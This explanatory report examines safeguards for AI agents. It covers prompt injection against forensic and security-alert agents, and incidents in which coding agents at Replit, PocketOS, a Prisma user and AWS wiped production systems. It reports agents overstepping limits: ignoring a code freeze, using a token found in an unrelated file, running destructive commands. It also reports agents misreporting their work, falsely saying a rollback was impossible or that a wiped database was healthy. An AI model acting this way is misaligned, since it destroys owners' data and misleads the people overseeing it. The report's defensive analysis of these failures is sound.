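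GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones resist planted instructions better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which attackers succeeded in 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, depending on the model. The Decoder reports that in a test by Gray Swan, the security firm behind that competition, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Neither test used forensic evidence. A suspect can also plant many notes on one disk, so the chance that at least one works may be high even if each is unlikely to.

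Agents find false claims harder to resist than commands. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a large company's network and had Gemini 4 decide which security alerts to dismiss. Fixed commands in the attacker's data did not cause it to dismiss any real attacks. Canale then had another model write plausible excuses, such as a claim that engineers had approved a debugging program for an urgent repair. Gemini 4 had dismissed 4 of 28 attacks without manipulation. When each of the remaining 24 came with one excuse, it dismissed 17% of them.

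Lies don't always work either. Breitinger and colleagues cite an experiment by Thornton in which comments claiming that someone had already audited the code did not significantly change the verdicts of eight models. Those models could check the code itself, but the agent with the rhino photographs had only the suspect's description.

### What each safeguard stops

Disconnecting the examiner's computer from the network stops the outbound request completely. This is also long-standing practice. SWGDE's *Best Practices for Computer Forensic Examinations*, from a working group that sets guidelines for the field, calls for an isolated workstation. Some forensic programs have to contact a licence server, so a firewall can allow that connection and block the rest. A more sophisticated attack might still use the allowed connection.

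A narrow write tool reduces the damage from unwanted files. Breitinger and colleagues suggest building one into Autopsy that can save only to a subfolder of the case, with limits on the size or frequency of writes. Autopsy's developer already restricts writes in another product, Cyber Triage, where an AI can add only notes marked as AI-generated and scores marked as AI suggestions. An injected instruction could still produce a false note, but a colleague would see from the label that it came from the AI and not from the disk-copying software.

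Asking the examiner to approve every tool call is a weaker safeguard. The program that ran the model in these experiments requires approval by default, but it also lets the examiner allow everything with a single click. After dozens of harmless requests to read files, an examiner may well do that.

Marking the evidence as untrusted takes almost no effort. The examiner adds an instruction that case material comes from a third party and contains no orders, or the software wraps every tool result in markers to the same effect. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, such an instruction cut the attack success rate from 31.3% to 0.6% without reducing accuracy on clean messages.

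Other results are less impressive. Pandey and Bhujang tested GPT-4o mini, a small, older model, on artificial security logs. Marking reduced the success rate of messages that claimed to come from a security administrator from 68% to 15%. When the model wrote summaries, though, marking reduced the success rate of fake log endings followed by a false verdict only from 96% to 75%. Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, combined stricter prompts with filters on what the model read and wrote. This prevented about nine in ten attacks, leaving a residual vulnerability of 8.4%.

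Marking the evidence can signal that a model shouldn't obey it, but doesn't show which parts are true. In Canale's simulation, the model accepted the excuses even though it had already been instructed to treat every field as untrusted data.

Breitinger and colleagues tested only one safeguard themselves, a tool that gave the model access to the photographs. It worked for one of the two models they tried, gemma-4-12b, which reversed its answer and reported that the note contradicted the pictures. This result complicates the case for least privilege, because the agent became harder to deceive when it could read more. The text-only server had withheld the pictures the model needed to detect the lie. But sending images exposes more of the case to whoever hosts the model, and an image can also contain planted text.

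An examiner can also test the whole set-up in advance by planting a harmless instruction and watching whether the agent follows it. A pass is less informative than a failure, because it shows only that the agent resisted that particular wording.

### Why read-only access doesn't keep the conclusion true

An agent without write or network access can't create the unwanted file or send the outbound request, even if the note completely fools the model. Breitinger and colleagues found that only their false-answer attack ran on Autopsy's server alone.

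Removing tools wouldn't have prevented this attack, because the model that Pandey and Bhujang tested had none. It only received log entries and returned text, yet the false administrator messages misled it. A model needs no permissions to give a wrong answer, and that answer can cause an examiner to drop a lead or accuse the wrong suspect.

An agent's report that the disk contains nothing relevant gives no one a reason to examine the evidence again, even though an intact copy makes that possible.

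Independent checks can help if they use evidence that the suspect didn't control. Some of the forensic competition's entries checked that each finding cited a genuine record. The triceratops answer would have passed such a check, because the note existed and contained the claim, but looking at the photographs would have exposed it. The false report of a corrupt disk would conflict with the hashes recorded during copying. Ordinary code can test a claim that a file is on a list of known harmless files by looking up the file's hash in the real list. A second model that reads only the same note may make the same mistake.

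Canale tested this kind of protection in the simulated network. The strongest version of the system combined records from many parts of the network, and fixed rules sent the most serious alerts to human analysts whatever the model concluded. Of 127 detected attacks, 102 reached analysts this way. Canale then had an attacker invent excuses for seven of the others. Gemini 4 dismissed the targeted alert in two cases, but analysts still learned of both attacks because each had triggered another alert that the attacker couldn't influence. The protection was incomplete. In three later simulations without such excuses, the model's decisions hid four detected attacks from analysts.

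Pandey and Bhujang recommend that a model cite the specific fields behind any verdict of "harmless", and that it never advise taking no action unless software can check the supporting evidence. For forensic work, SWGDE already expects findings to be replicable and tells examiners to analyse data by hand where automated tools may have missed something. Casey, Jones and colleagues (2026), a group of forensic practitioners, call the examiner's duty to validate results "non-delegable". Breitinger and colleagues want examiners to treat a model's output as a hypothesis, but warn that human review fails when the examiner never sees the planted text or trusts the answer too readily.

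An agent's answer is also harder to check when it reports finding nothing. The examiner can open an incriminating photograph that the agent reports, but fully checking a report that there are none means searching the disk again, which is the work the agent was supposed to save. A quicker option is to inspect a sample of the files the agent dismissed. Where the agent's answer rests on a note like the one about the triceratopses, the examiner can also delete the note from a disposable copy and ask the agent again.

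## Replit and the separate database for agents

A forensic agent can do most of its work with read-only access to evidence, but an agent that builds or repairs software also has to change data, for example by adding a column to a table or inserting and deleting test orders. It needs a database that it can safely damage. Replit makes an agent that builds web applications from plain-language requests. According to the company's announcement, quoted by PulseAugur, its applications originally used a single database for both development and live customer data.

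### The deletion of July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application around a database of business executives. He had worked with Replit's agent for nine days when it deleted the database, according to a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

Most of the details come from Lemkin's posts and screenshots. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. Tianzhou (2026) reports in *How to Prevent an AI Agent From Dropping Your Production Database* that the project's instruction file contained the line "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. At 4:26 a.m., the agent received empty results from some queries and ran `npm run db:push`, which deleted every table. Such commands change a database to match the structure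 described in the program's code, and may delete tables in the process.

The agent then wrote that it had panicked and destroyed the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. It also told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, was impossible because no version of the database had survived. In a post reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin reported that the rollback did work. The record counts and the claim of panic come from the same unreliable source as the false statement about the rollback. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is also generated text, and may not describe what led to the command.

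Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data during development and called this "unacceptable". The Stack quotes him as adding that Replit had backups and could restore a project's entire state with one click. He did not explain the cause, but NDTV reports that he promised a postmortem and a refund. Both sides therefore agree that the agent deleted the data and that backups existed. The evidence for the timing, the wording of the warnings and the agent's statements comes from Lemkin. The lasting damage was small. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that the application was a demo and that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

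### Why the written freeze failed

Lemkin's freeze, like Protocol SIFT's rule against altering evidence, was a text instruction to the model. The database had no record of it and checked only the agent's credential, which allowed the agent to delete tables.

Within days, Replit announced automatic separation of development and production databases, and a planning-only mode. Had Lemkin's databases been separated, the same command would have emptied the development database and left the production records intact. In the planning-only mode, a user can discuss the work with the agent without it changing anything. This helps someone who wants advice during a freeze, but the user has to leave the mode to build anything, and then only the separation protects the live data.

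According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database but can read it through a replica, a read-only copy that Replit keeps up to date. When the user publishes a new version of the application, Replit lists the changes to the database's structure and flags those that could remove data. The user can test the application on a copy of the production database with these changes made, and Replit applies them to the production database only after the user approves them.

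An agent's mistake can still reach production if the user approves it. For example, if the agent renames a column and the user doesn't confirm that it is a rename, Replit drops the column's data. The separation also covers only databases that Replit manages. If an application's owner has saved a credential for an outside database in the project, Replit's restriction on its own production database doesn't limit what that credential allows.

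Some users disliked the change. In the forum thread *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, one user found separate databases "a little annoying" during active development, and another suggested pointing the production application at the development database, which would undo the protection. A user in *Support for moving and updating databases between dev and production* had a more serious complaint about the early version. They needed to convert a column of live data at the same moment they changed the code that used it, and saw no way to do it. People will bypass the separation if they have no workable way to make approved changes.

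### How a disposable branch works

A development database with a few sample records is safe but unrealistic. To find out why a live system fails, or whether a repair will work on real data, an agent needs something close to a copy of production, and it may need many such copies. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (Liu, Ponnapalli et al., 2025) reports that at the database company Neon, agents created 20 times as many branches as people did and performed 50 times as many rollbacks. A branch is a separate version of a database that can be changed without affecting the original. The paper calls a full duplicate for each branch "prohibitively expensive". Most systems instead use copy-on-write storage, which copies data only when it is changed.

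With block-level copy-on-write, the process runs as follows:

1. The storage system keeps the database in small blocks, typically of 4 to 64 kilobytes. To create a branch, it makes a new index that points to the existing blocks.
2. The agent reads from the branch and receives the same blocks that production uses.
3. When the agent changes a record, the system writes a new version of that block and points the branch's index to it. Production's index still points to the old block.
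4. The agent tests its change on the branch, for instance by running the application's own tests.
5. A person or a program compares the branch with its starting point to see exactly what changed.
6. Someone approves the change, and separate software with its own credential applies it to production.
7. The owner deletes the branch.

In step 6, the software normally runs the approved commands again on production, because replacing production with the branch would erase the orders customers have placed since the branch was created.

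A full copy of a 500 GB database needs another 500 GB of storage and takes about 42 minutes at 200 megabytes per second. If an agent changes 2 GB of the data, a branch needs about 2 GB plus its index, and the system can create it without copying the data first. Ten such agents would need 5,000 GB for full copies, or about 20 GB plus indexes for branches.

This assumes that the altered data fills whole blocks. If the 2 GB is instead ten million 200-byte records scattered at random through the database, the system has to copy a whole block for each changed record, unless it has already copied that block for another change. The branch then grows to about 76 GB with 8-kilobyte blocks, and to about 365 GB, nearly three-quarters of a full copy, with 64-kilobyte blocks.

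*BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent could use branches to investigate a failure. One of 1,000 recorded transactions has corrupted a database, and nobody knows which. The agent branches from an earlier state known to be good, replays the first 500 transactions and checks for the error. If the error appears, the agent discards the branch and replays the first 250 on a new one. If not, it replays the first 750. By halving the range each time, it finds the transaction after about ten branches without using the production database.

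Ang and colleagues also measured how branching affects speed and storage. They gave six systems two hours for each of five kinds of agent work, and no system completed all five. Neon gives each branch its own computing resources, so reads stayed fast, but creating a branch took 25 times as long as on its rival Dolt. Neon's hosted service also allowed only 20 live branches at once. Dolt created branches almost instantly, but its reads were between 5 and 4,000 times slower than Neon's as branches and changes accumulated. In the software development test, Neon used 43 times as much extra storage as Dolt. Ang and colleagues warn that this figure is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because Neon's storage reports were unreliable and the two systems completed different amounts of work.

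These limits matter most to agents that explore hundreds of alternatives. Five of the six systems completed the failure investigation, which needed only a few short-lived branches. The gap in step 5, where only Dolt had full built-in support for comparing and merging branches, is more relevant to an owner who wants to review an agent's work.

Newer systems remove some of the limits. *Git4Data* (2026) describes a test in which 1,000 agents each created a branch at the same time, with negligible overhead per branch. The shared processors and disks became the bottleneck. Running branches on the same hardware as production therefore protects the live data but may still let agents slow the live service. *Chronos* (2026) addresses applications that keep data in several kinds of database, where an agent given a branch of one database still works with the live versions of the others unless someone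 coordinates branches across all of them.

### When the disposable database is the real one

In July 2026, a tool called Prisma wiped a developer's production database because it treated the database as disposable. Prisma lets programmers describe a database's structure in code and then changes the database to match. It records each change as a migration, which is a file of commands, and runs the migrations in order.

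Before Prisma plans a new migration, it works out what database structure the existing migrations produce. It does this by emptying a scratch database, called the shadow database, and replaying the whole migration history there. Madden (2026), who leads the engineering team behind Prisma's database software, explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that this wipe happens at the start of every run, without a prompt. Prisma usually creates the shadow database itself, but many hosting companies don't allow that, so the user has to supply an address. If the user supplies the production database's address, Prisma erases production and rebuilds its tables without the data.

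The developer described the incident in a pseudonymous Reddit post. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) quotes the opening, in which the developer writes that they decided to try Claude Code and it wiped their entire database "within 10 mins". Older models had worked on the same project without doing so. Antipov (2026) summarises the rest of the post in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to a live database at Supabase, a hosting company, and let it run commands and repair the database's structure by itself. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff` with the production address as the shadow address.

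The reset erased all 22 tables, including nearly 130 records describing software tools, the settings for 21 comparison pages, and the site's users and their reviews. It did not recreate two of the tables, even empty, because the project's outdated migration files didn't include them. Within minutes the agent reported that it had destroyed the database and was at fault, which was more accurate than what Replit's agent had told Lemkin. The developer recovered most of the content from backups and other sources but had to rebuild part of the site.

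Nobody has published a log of that session, but a very similar case from the same month is better documented. Wisp, which makes software for managing blogs, lost its own production database to the same command and found the agent's saved transcript. According to Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe*, the agent had taken the production credential from a settings file left over from earlier debugging. Seconds before running the command, it wrote "Read-only checks only: no edits, no writes." Afterwards it reported that production was healthy. The first customer to return received a new account 72 seconds after the wipe.

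Wisp's agent was trying only to read, and the command's name, "diff", suggests a harmless comparison, so an instruction to avoid changes would probably not have helped. Wisp's *How to Give Claude Code Production Access Without Destroying Your Database* recommends a read-only database account, because the database itself would then have rejected the wipe.

People may make this mistake too. On the support forum of Railway, another hosting company, yura250292 (2026) reported in *Production Data Loss* that the same command had emptied a production database with no usable backup. On the same forum, yousefnijim described the apparent loss of data from 37 tables in *Production PostgreSQL data wiped*. Neither user mentioned an agent. The tool itself was hazardous, and an agent with broad permissions can run into the same problem within minutes.

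Since version 6.15, Prisma has refused to run its most destructive commands when it detects an agent, unless a person consents. On 17 July 2026, eleven days before the Supabase case, Prisma (2026) announced that it had extended this check to `db push --accept-data-loss`. The Supabase database was lost through a different command, `migrate diff`. A list of dangerous commands protects only against the dangers that someone has noticed, and the list of blocked programs on Valhuntir's Linux server has the same limit.

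Prisma 8 removes the shadow database. It plans a migration by comparing two descriptions of the database structure, without connecting to any database, and the migration won't run on a database that isn't at the expected starting point. Madden concedes that no tool can stop a program that holds the production credential from connecting directly and running any command. Prisma therefore plans to offer a service that runs migrations remotely, so that neither the developer nor the agent needs permission to change production.

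Neither Replit's separate database nor database branches protect production if the agent holds a credential that can change it. This risk affects a growing number of databases. Knight (2026) reports in *Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance* that agents now create 60% of new Supabase databases.

### Personal data on every branch

A branch of a shop's production database exposes customers' details just as a full copy does. Ten branches may share one set of blocks on disk, but they let ten agents read those details, often with separate credentials and logs for each. If the shop deletes a customer's record from production at their request, any branch made earlier still points to the old block that contains it. Deleting the branch may not erase the record either. Ang and colleagues found that Dolt keeps the full history of its data, including data from branches that an agent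 has discarded.

Masking can protect personal data in the copies by replacing sensitive values with realistic, consistent stand-ins, as Hilgert and colleagues suggested for forensic evidence. Anna Berg at 12 Mill Lane might become Clara Holt at 48 High Street on all her orders. Masking also uses storage, because changing a record on a branch copies its block. If personal data fills 40 GB of the 500 GB database, the owner can mask it once on a parent branch and create the agents' branches from there. Ten agents that each change 2 GB would then bring the added storage to about 60 GB. The agents' credentials must not let them open the unmasked original or create a branch from a time before the masking.

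Masking often misses identifying details. A program that replaces only the name column will leave "please ring Anna's sister on this number" in the delivery notes. A rare combination of birth date, postcode and purchases can also identify someone after their name is removed.

Synthetic data goes further by replacing real customers and orders with invented ones. A program generates them with the same structure as the real data, and sometimes with similar statistics. If the generator doesn't reproduce real records, an agent can leak the whole database without exposing anyone. However, the invented data contains only the peculiarities that its designer or the statistical model behind it included.

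Both methods can hide the fault an agent is looking for. Suppose a planned change requires every account to have a unique email address, but two old accounts share one. The change will fail on production, but it will succeed on the masked branch if the masking program gives each account a different address. Masking can also hide a crash caused by an apostrophe in a surname or a space after a postcode. It usually keeps the number of records and the links between them, so the agent can still discover that one customer with 200,000 orders makes a page time out. A synthetic database may have no such customer.

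Several of the changes Replit lists as risky can fail because of data already in the database. Changing a column's type fails if some existing values don't convert, and adding a uniqueness rule fails if existing rows break it. A test on invented records can miss both problems. Replit therefore lets users try a change on a migrated copy of the real data before publishing, and Prisma plans a similar check on a duplicate of the production database.

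An owner can combine the two approaches by letting the agent develop a change on masked data and having separate software test it on a full branch that the agent cannot read. The software must filter error messages before returning the result to the agent, because a database that rejects a duplicate email address may include the address in the error message.

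## Deletions at AWS and PocketOS through credentials with too much reach

Even an agent with its own database can get a production credential that nobody meant to give it. It can inherit one by running under the account of the person who started it, with all of that person's permissions, or find a password or token that somebody left in a file. Amazon's agent Kiro reportedly disrupted a cloud service in December 2025 with inherited permissions. In April 2026, an agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, deleted the production database with a token it had found.

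### Kiro and the engineer's permissions

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon sells and that engineers at its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), also use. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter. In mid-December 2025, engineers let Kiro make some changes to a system that customers use. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the system ran, causing a 13-hour interruption. Engineers often repair test systems this way because it clears out every leftover fault at once, but on a live system customers have to wait for the rebuild.

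The engineer's role (the set of permissions attached to an account) allowed more than AWS had expected. Kiro had the same permissions because AWS treated it as an extension of its operator. AWS would normally have required a second person to approve such a change, but these engineers didn't need that approval, so only the engineer could stop the plan. By default, Kiro asks its user before taking any action, but a senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention".

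Amazon attributes the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It says the event affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their AWS spending, in one of the two AWS regions in mainland China, and that no customer enquired about it. Amazon calls the interruption brief but doesn't say how long it lasted. The Financial Times also reported a second incident, involving another Amazon coding tool. Amazon first replied that this incident hadn't affected a customer-facing service, and later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

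### What the dispute changes

Both sides agree that the engineer's account had too many permissions, but they disagree about whether it mattered that an agent was using them. Amazon argues that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same interruption. The role's permissions did allow that, but an engineer may have permission to delete a live environment for years without ever considering deletion as a repair, while an agent may consider it on its first day. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

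A later dispute doesn't settle the matter. Fortune (2026) reported in March that internal Amazon documents had originally cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". According to CNBC, someone removed the reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss the incidents, which involved Amazon's online shop, not Cost Explorer. Amazon replied that only one of them had involved AI tools, and that its systems had let an engineering team's error have a broader impact than it should have. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, dates Amazon's two public rebuttals to about 20 February and 11 March. The deleted phrase shows that somebody at Amazon suspected a connection, but the early draft may have been wrong about the cause.

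If Amazon is right, the remedy is to correct the engineer's role, but if the agent's behaviour also contributed, the agent should have fewer permissions than the engineer. Giving the agent a separate identity, with a role that can't delete production resources, covers both possibilities. AWS would then have refused Kiro's request whatever the engineer's role allowed. This is the earliest control that would have stopped the deletion while still letting engineers delete things when they need to. Somebody could misconfigure the agent's role too, but it would at least be written for one purpose.

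Amazon instead made peer review mandatory for production access and trained its staff. Peer review takes effect only when someone is about to use the access, and it depends on the reviewer's attention. It is still a useful second barrier, since a colleague would probably question a plan to delete a live environment.

The dispute also shows why a common rule for agents is too weak. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a study by the data security company Cyera, recommends that an agent never exceed the permissions of the user it represents. By the Financial Times' account, Kiro followed that rule. The user's permissions are a sensible upper limit, but most tasks require far fewer.

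Inherited access seems to be common. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a survey of 228 IT and security professionals for the Cloud Security Alliance, a not-for-profit that promotes good security practice. Respondents could choose several answers when asked how their agents identify themselves; 31% said agents use a human user's identity, 43% said they use shared service accounts, and 36% said they have their own identity. Only 18% said that an agent's access typically depends on its own permissions. Aembit, which sells software for managing agents' access, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

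Only 32% of Baron's respondents said they could very clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a person's. When an agent works under an engineer's identity, the access log may record only the engineer's name. Giving the agent its own identity also makes it easier to tell whether a person or an agent caused an outage.

### The token at PocketOS

Jer Crane, who founded PocketOS, described its loss in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The company was using the agent in Cursor, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. Its database ran on Railway, the hosting company on whose forum other users reported losing data to Prisma. In Crane's account, the agent gained and used its access in this order:

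1. The agent was working on a routine task in staging, a separate environment where developers rehearse changes before they reach customers.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch and chose to fix it by deleting a volume, which is the virtual disk that holds a database's files.
3. It looked for a token that would let it do so and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of PocketOS's services.
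4. The token worked for every operation in Railway's API, the interface through which programs control an account. Crane says that nothing in Railway's process for creating tokens had warned of this.
5. The agent sent one request, `volumeDelete`, with the token and the volume's identifier. Railway checked the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation.
6. The volume belonged to production. Railway's backups of the volume disappeared with it. The deletion took nine seconds.

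Nobody gave the agent new permissions at any step; it acquired them in the third by reading a file. Railway could not tell from the token that an agent was using it, because this kind of token works for anyone who presents it. Abdelwahab explains in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the API treated the request like one from a company's automated release software.

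Text instructions didn't prevent this deletion either. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had broken its rules. One rule it quoted prohibits destructive "git commands" that the user hasn't requested. Git tracks versions of code, and a request to Railway isn't a git command, so the rule didn't literally cover the deletion. Like the Replit agent's claim to have panicked, what Crane calls the agent's "confession" is weak evidence of why it acted. The deletion request is better documented because it appears in both Crane's account and Railway's.

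Crane also quotes Cursor's documentation, which advertises "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop tool calls from destroying production environments. They evidently didn't stop this one.

### When it happened and what PocketOS lost

The deletion took place on Friday 24 April 2026, although some reports date it to 25 April. Crane wrote that it had happened the previous afternoon, a Friday, and the day after a Railway announcement of 23 April. ForkLog's *AI Agent Cursor Deletes Startup’s Database in Nine Seconds* (2026) reproduces his post, dated Saturday 25 April. AI Incident Database's *Cursor*, a list of incidents involving that company, also gives 24 April. A news report in the same database gives "Friday, April 25", probably because its writer combined the right weekday with the date of the post.

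On the Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct newer reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data.

Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer has set up any backups. On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, in a message reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Abdelwahab writes that the customer is back "with all their data".

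The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports instead that a three-month gap remained, although it also reports that Railway had used its disaster backups. PocketOS had first restored a three-month-old backup, so the article probably combines the situations before and after Railway's recovery. PocketOS probably got back all or nearly all of its data. The lasting harm was a weekend of disrupted rentals and the work of reconciling the records.

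Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, first replied on X that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". The company then changed its API and promised to make it clearer what each token can access. Cursor apparently didn't reply in public, and neither Tom's Hardware nor The Deep Dive found a statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

### Which controls would have worked

A separate identity for the agent would have stopped Kiro, but it wouldn't have been enough at PocketOS. The agent there could still have sent Railway the token from the file, no matter how few permissions it had of its own.

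A narrower token seems the obvious remedy. Crane complains that every Railway token is "effectively root", with no limits on the operation, the environment or the resource. Abdelwahab disagrees and lists four kinds of access:

- An account token covers everything in the account.
- A workspace token covers one workspace.
- A project token covers one project, and the user can narrow it to a single environment.
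- OAuth, meant for outside applications that act for a user, grants only the permissions that the user approves.

Crane's token was the broadest type. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required.

A token limited to one environment would have stopped the deletion only if that environment was not production. But Crane needed the token to manage domains, and if these belonged to the live service, the token had to work in production. The account, workspace and project tokens differ in where they work, and Abdelwahab mentions no limit on what they can do there. Even the narrowest production token could therefore probably still have deleted the production volume. PocketOS needed a token that could only change domains, which is why Crane asks for limits by operation as well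 as by environment.

The earliest control PocketOS could have applied on its own was to keep the token where the agent couldn't read it. The company could have run the agent in an isolated workspace containing only the staging code and a staging credential, and stored the domain token in a password manager. When the agent hit the credential mismatch, it would then have had to report it or try something less harmful. Limiting what an agent can read is useful even when confidentiality isn't a concern, because some of the text on a developer's computer grants permission to act. Hiding a single token is simple, but years of work can leave many forgotten ones on a laptop, and an agent could do damage with any one of them. Short-lived credentials reduce this risk because forgotten tokens expire.

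Railway's Model Context Protocol server offers agents a fixed set of tools and leaves no tokens on the user's disk. Abdelwahab claims this makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue". But like the forensic servers, it can't restrain an agent that also has a shell. Such an agent can still use an old token to call the API directly, as the PocketOS agent did.

The last control in the sequence is a delay before deletion. Railway already gave users who deleted a volume on its website 48 hours to change their mind, but its API deleted volumes immediately. Railway's staff knew about the difference. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on the company's forum, a user asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. An employee replied that deletion through the API was permanent and that the recovery window applied only to the website. Railway announced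 the same delay for the API on 1 May in its *Changelog #0288* (2026).

The delay is a minor inconvenience for someone who wants to erase personal data at once, but an agent can't skip it either. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), a user complained in August that a volume was still there after every attempt to delete it. Railway's support bot answered that the volume was in its 48-hour waiting period, which nobody could shorten.

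A delay on deleting volumes also doesn't protect against deletions inside a database. The Prisma command that emptied production databases left the volume in place, so the delay wouldn't have saved those records. A delay also helps only if someone notices the deletion in time. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, because the loss of a live database is hard to miss. If an agent deleted only some old backups, their owner might not find out until they needed one.

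### Backups that the agent can delete

PocketOS had recent backups, but Railway kept them in the same volume as the database and warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab gives a different technical account, writing that the API's deletion extended to the backups and made them look unavailable on the website. Either way, PocketOS couldn't restore them itself.

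A backup is useful because the event that destroys the original will probably leave the backup intact. Suppose an agent wipes a database once in 1,000 tasks, and one backup in 50 is unusable. If the two failures are independent, the owner loses both once in 50,000 tasks. If the request that wipes the database also deletes the backup, the owner loses both at least once in 1,000 tasks, which is no better than having no backup.

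A backup in another building is safe from a fire, but an agent with a credential for both places can still delete it. Madden, of the database toolmaker Prisma, mentions an agent that deleted a database on RDS, Amazon's database hosting service, along with its snapshots. Protecting a backup from an agent requires separate permissions. The owner can keep the backup in a different account, store that account's credentials where the agent can't read them, and have separate software write to it. If the agent has to make backups, its credential should allow it to add new ones but not to delete or overwrite old ones. Railway's disaster backups survived because the token couldn't delete them. They were entirely outside the customer's control, which protected the data but left Crane waiting all weekend to learn whether they existed.

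The credential should not let the agent read the backups either, unless its task requires it, because backups expose customers' details just as any other copy does.

A failed backup can turn one mistake into months of work, as happened with a Swedish reality competition, though it is disputed whether an AI agent made the mistake. In October, Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, relayed a report that an agent had deleted the final cut of a season. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* added that the agent had access to the production server. Five days later, Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported that the broadcaster, TV4, denied that an agent was responsible. TV4 blamed human error and a failed backup, according to Prada (2026), in *Did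 AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season*. Editors have to edit the whole season again, and the premiere has moved to 2027. TV4 knows more about its servers than the news sites do, but it also has its reputation to protect. The case shouldn't count as a confirmed deletion by an agent.

### How far the reports generalise

Researchers have tried to establish how common such incidents are by collecting published reports and by asking companies.

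For the largest collection, Halamish and Tokarev gathered 7,246 records from September 2023 to May 2026 from incident databases, the security press, research and online discussions. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to remove irrelevant records and sort the rest, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases in which agents caused damage in businesses. In 188 of them, according to the study's summary, an autonomous system harmed an organisation without any outside attacker.

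The study doesn't define the figure of 188 consistently. Elsewhere, it uses 188 for the cases that involved companies' production environments. Halamish and Tokarev sort the incidents into three categories of 59, 22 and 137 cases, which add up to 218, not 188 or 344. Some incidents may belong to more than one category, but the study doesn't explain the difference.

Some of the entries are doubtful too. A month after Crane and Railway had announced the recovery, the study stated that PocketOS had permanently lost some recent data. It also describes the disruptions at AWS without mentioning Amazon's denial. Other examples rest on a single user's complaint on GitHub. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor of the kind that Cyera used, also records "significant data loss". Collections repeat the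 errors of their sources, and sources can copy errors from each other, so several entries that agree may all go back to one early post.

Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 public cases between January and November 2025, then a sharp rise from December, which they connect to the spread of coding agents. That is plausible, but the number of cases would also rise if journalists had become more interested, or if agents had done more work without becoming more dangerous. We can't calculate a failure rate from the 7,246 records because they are reports of incidents and don't show how many tasks agents completed without damage.

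Public reports overrepresent dramatic events, such as a database being deleted in nine seconds. Halamish and Tokarev acknowledge that companies have little reason to disclose exposed secrets or excessive permissions, and may not notice them. The collection contains 65 deletions and 22 data exposures, but because of this bias, those counts don't show that agents delete data more often than they leak it.

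Surveys can include incidents that never became public, but their results vary widely. Cloud Security Alliance (2026) found that 65% of 418 respondents had experienced an incident involving an agent in the previous year. In Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), the figure was 47% of 445. Two random samples of the same population would rarely differ by more than about seven percentage points, so the 18-point gap must come largely from something else, such as the wording of the questions, the choice of respondents, or the few months between the surveys.

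The second survey also found that 53% of organisations had seen agents exceed their intended permissions. Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, reports a higher figure from a later survey by the research firm EMA. Neither percentage measures damage, since a company whose agent once opened the wrong folder counts the same as one that lost its database.

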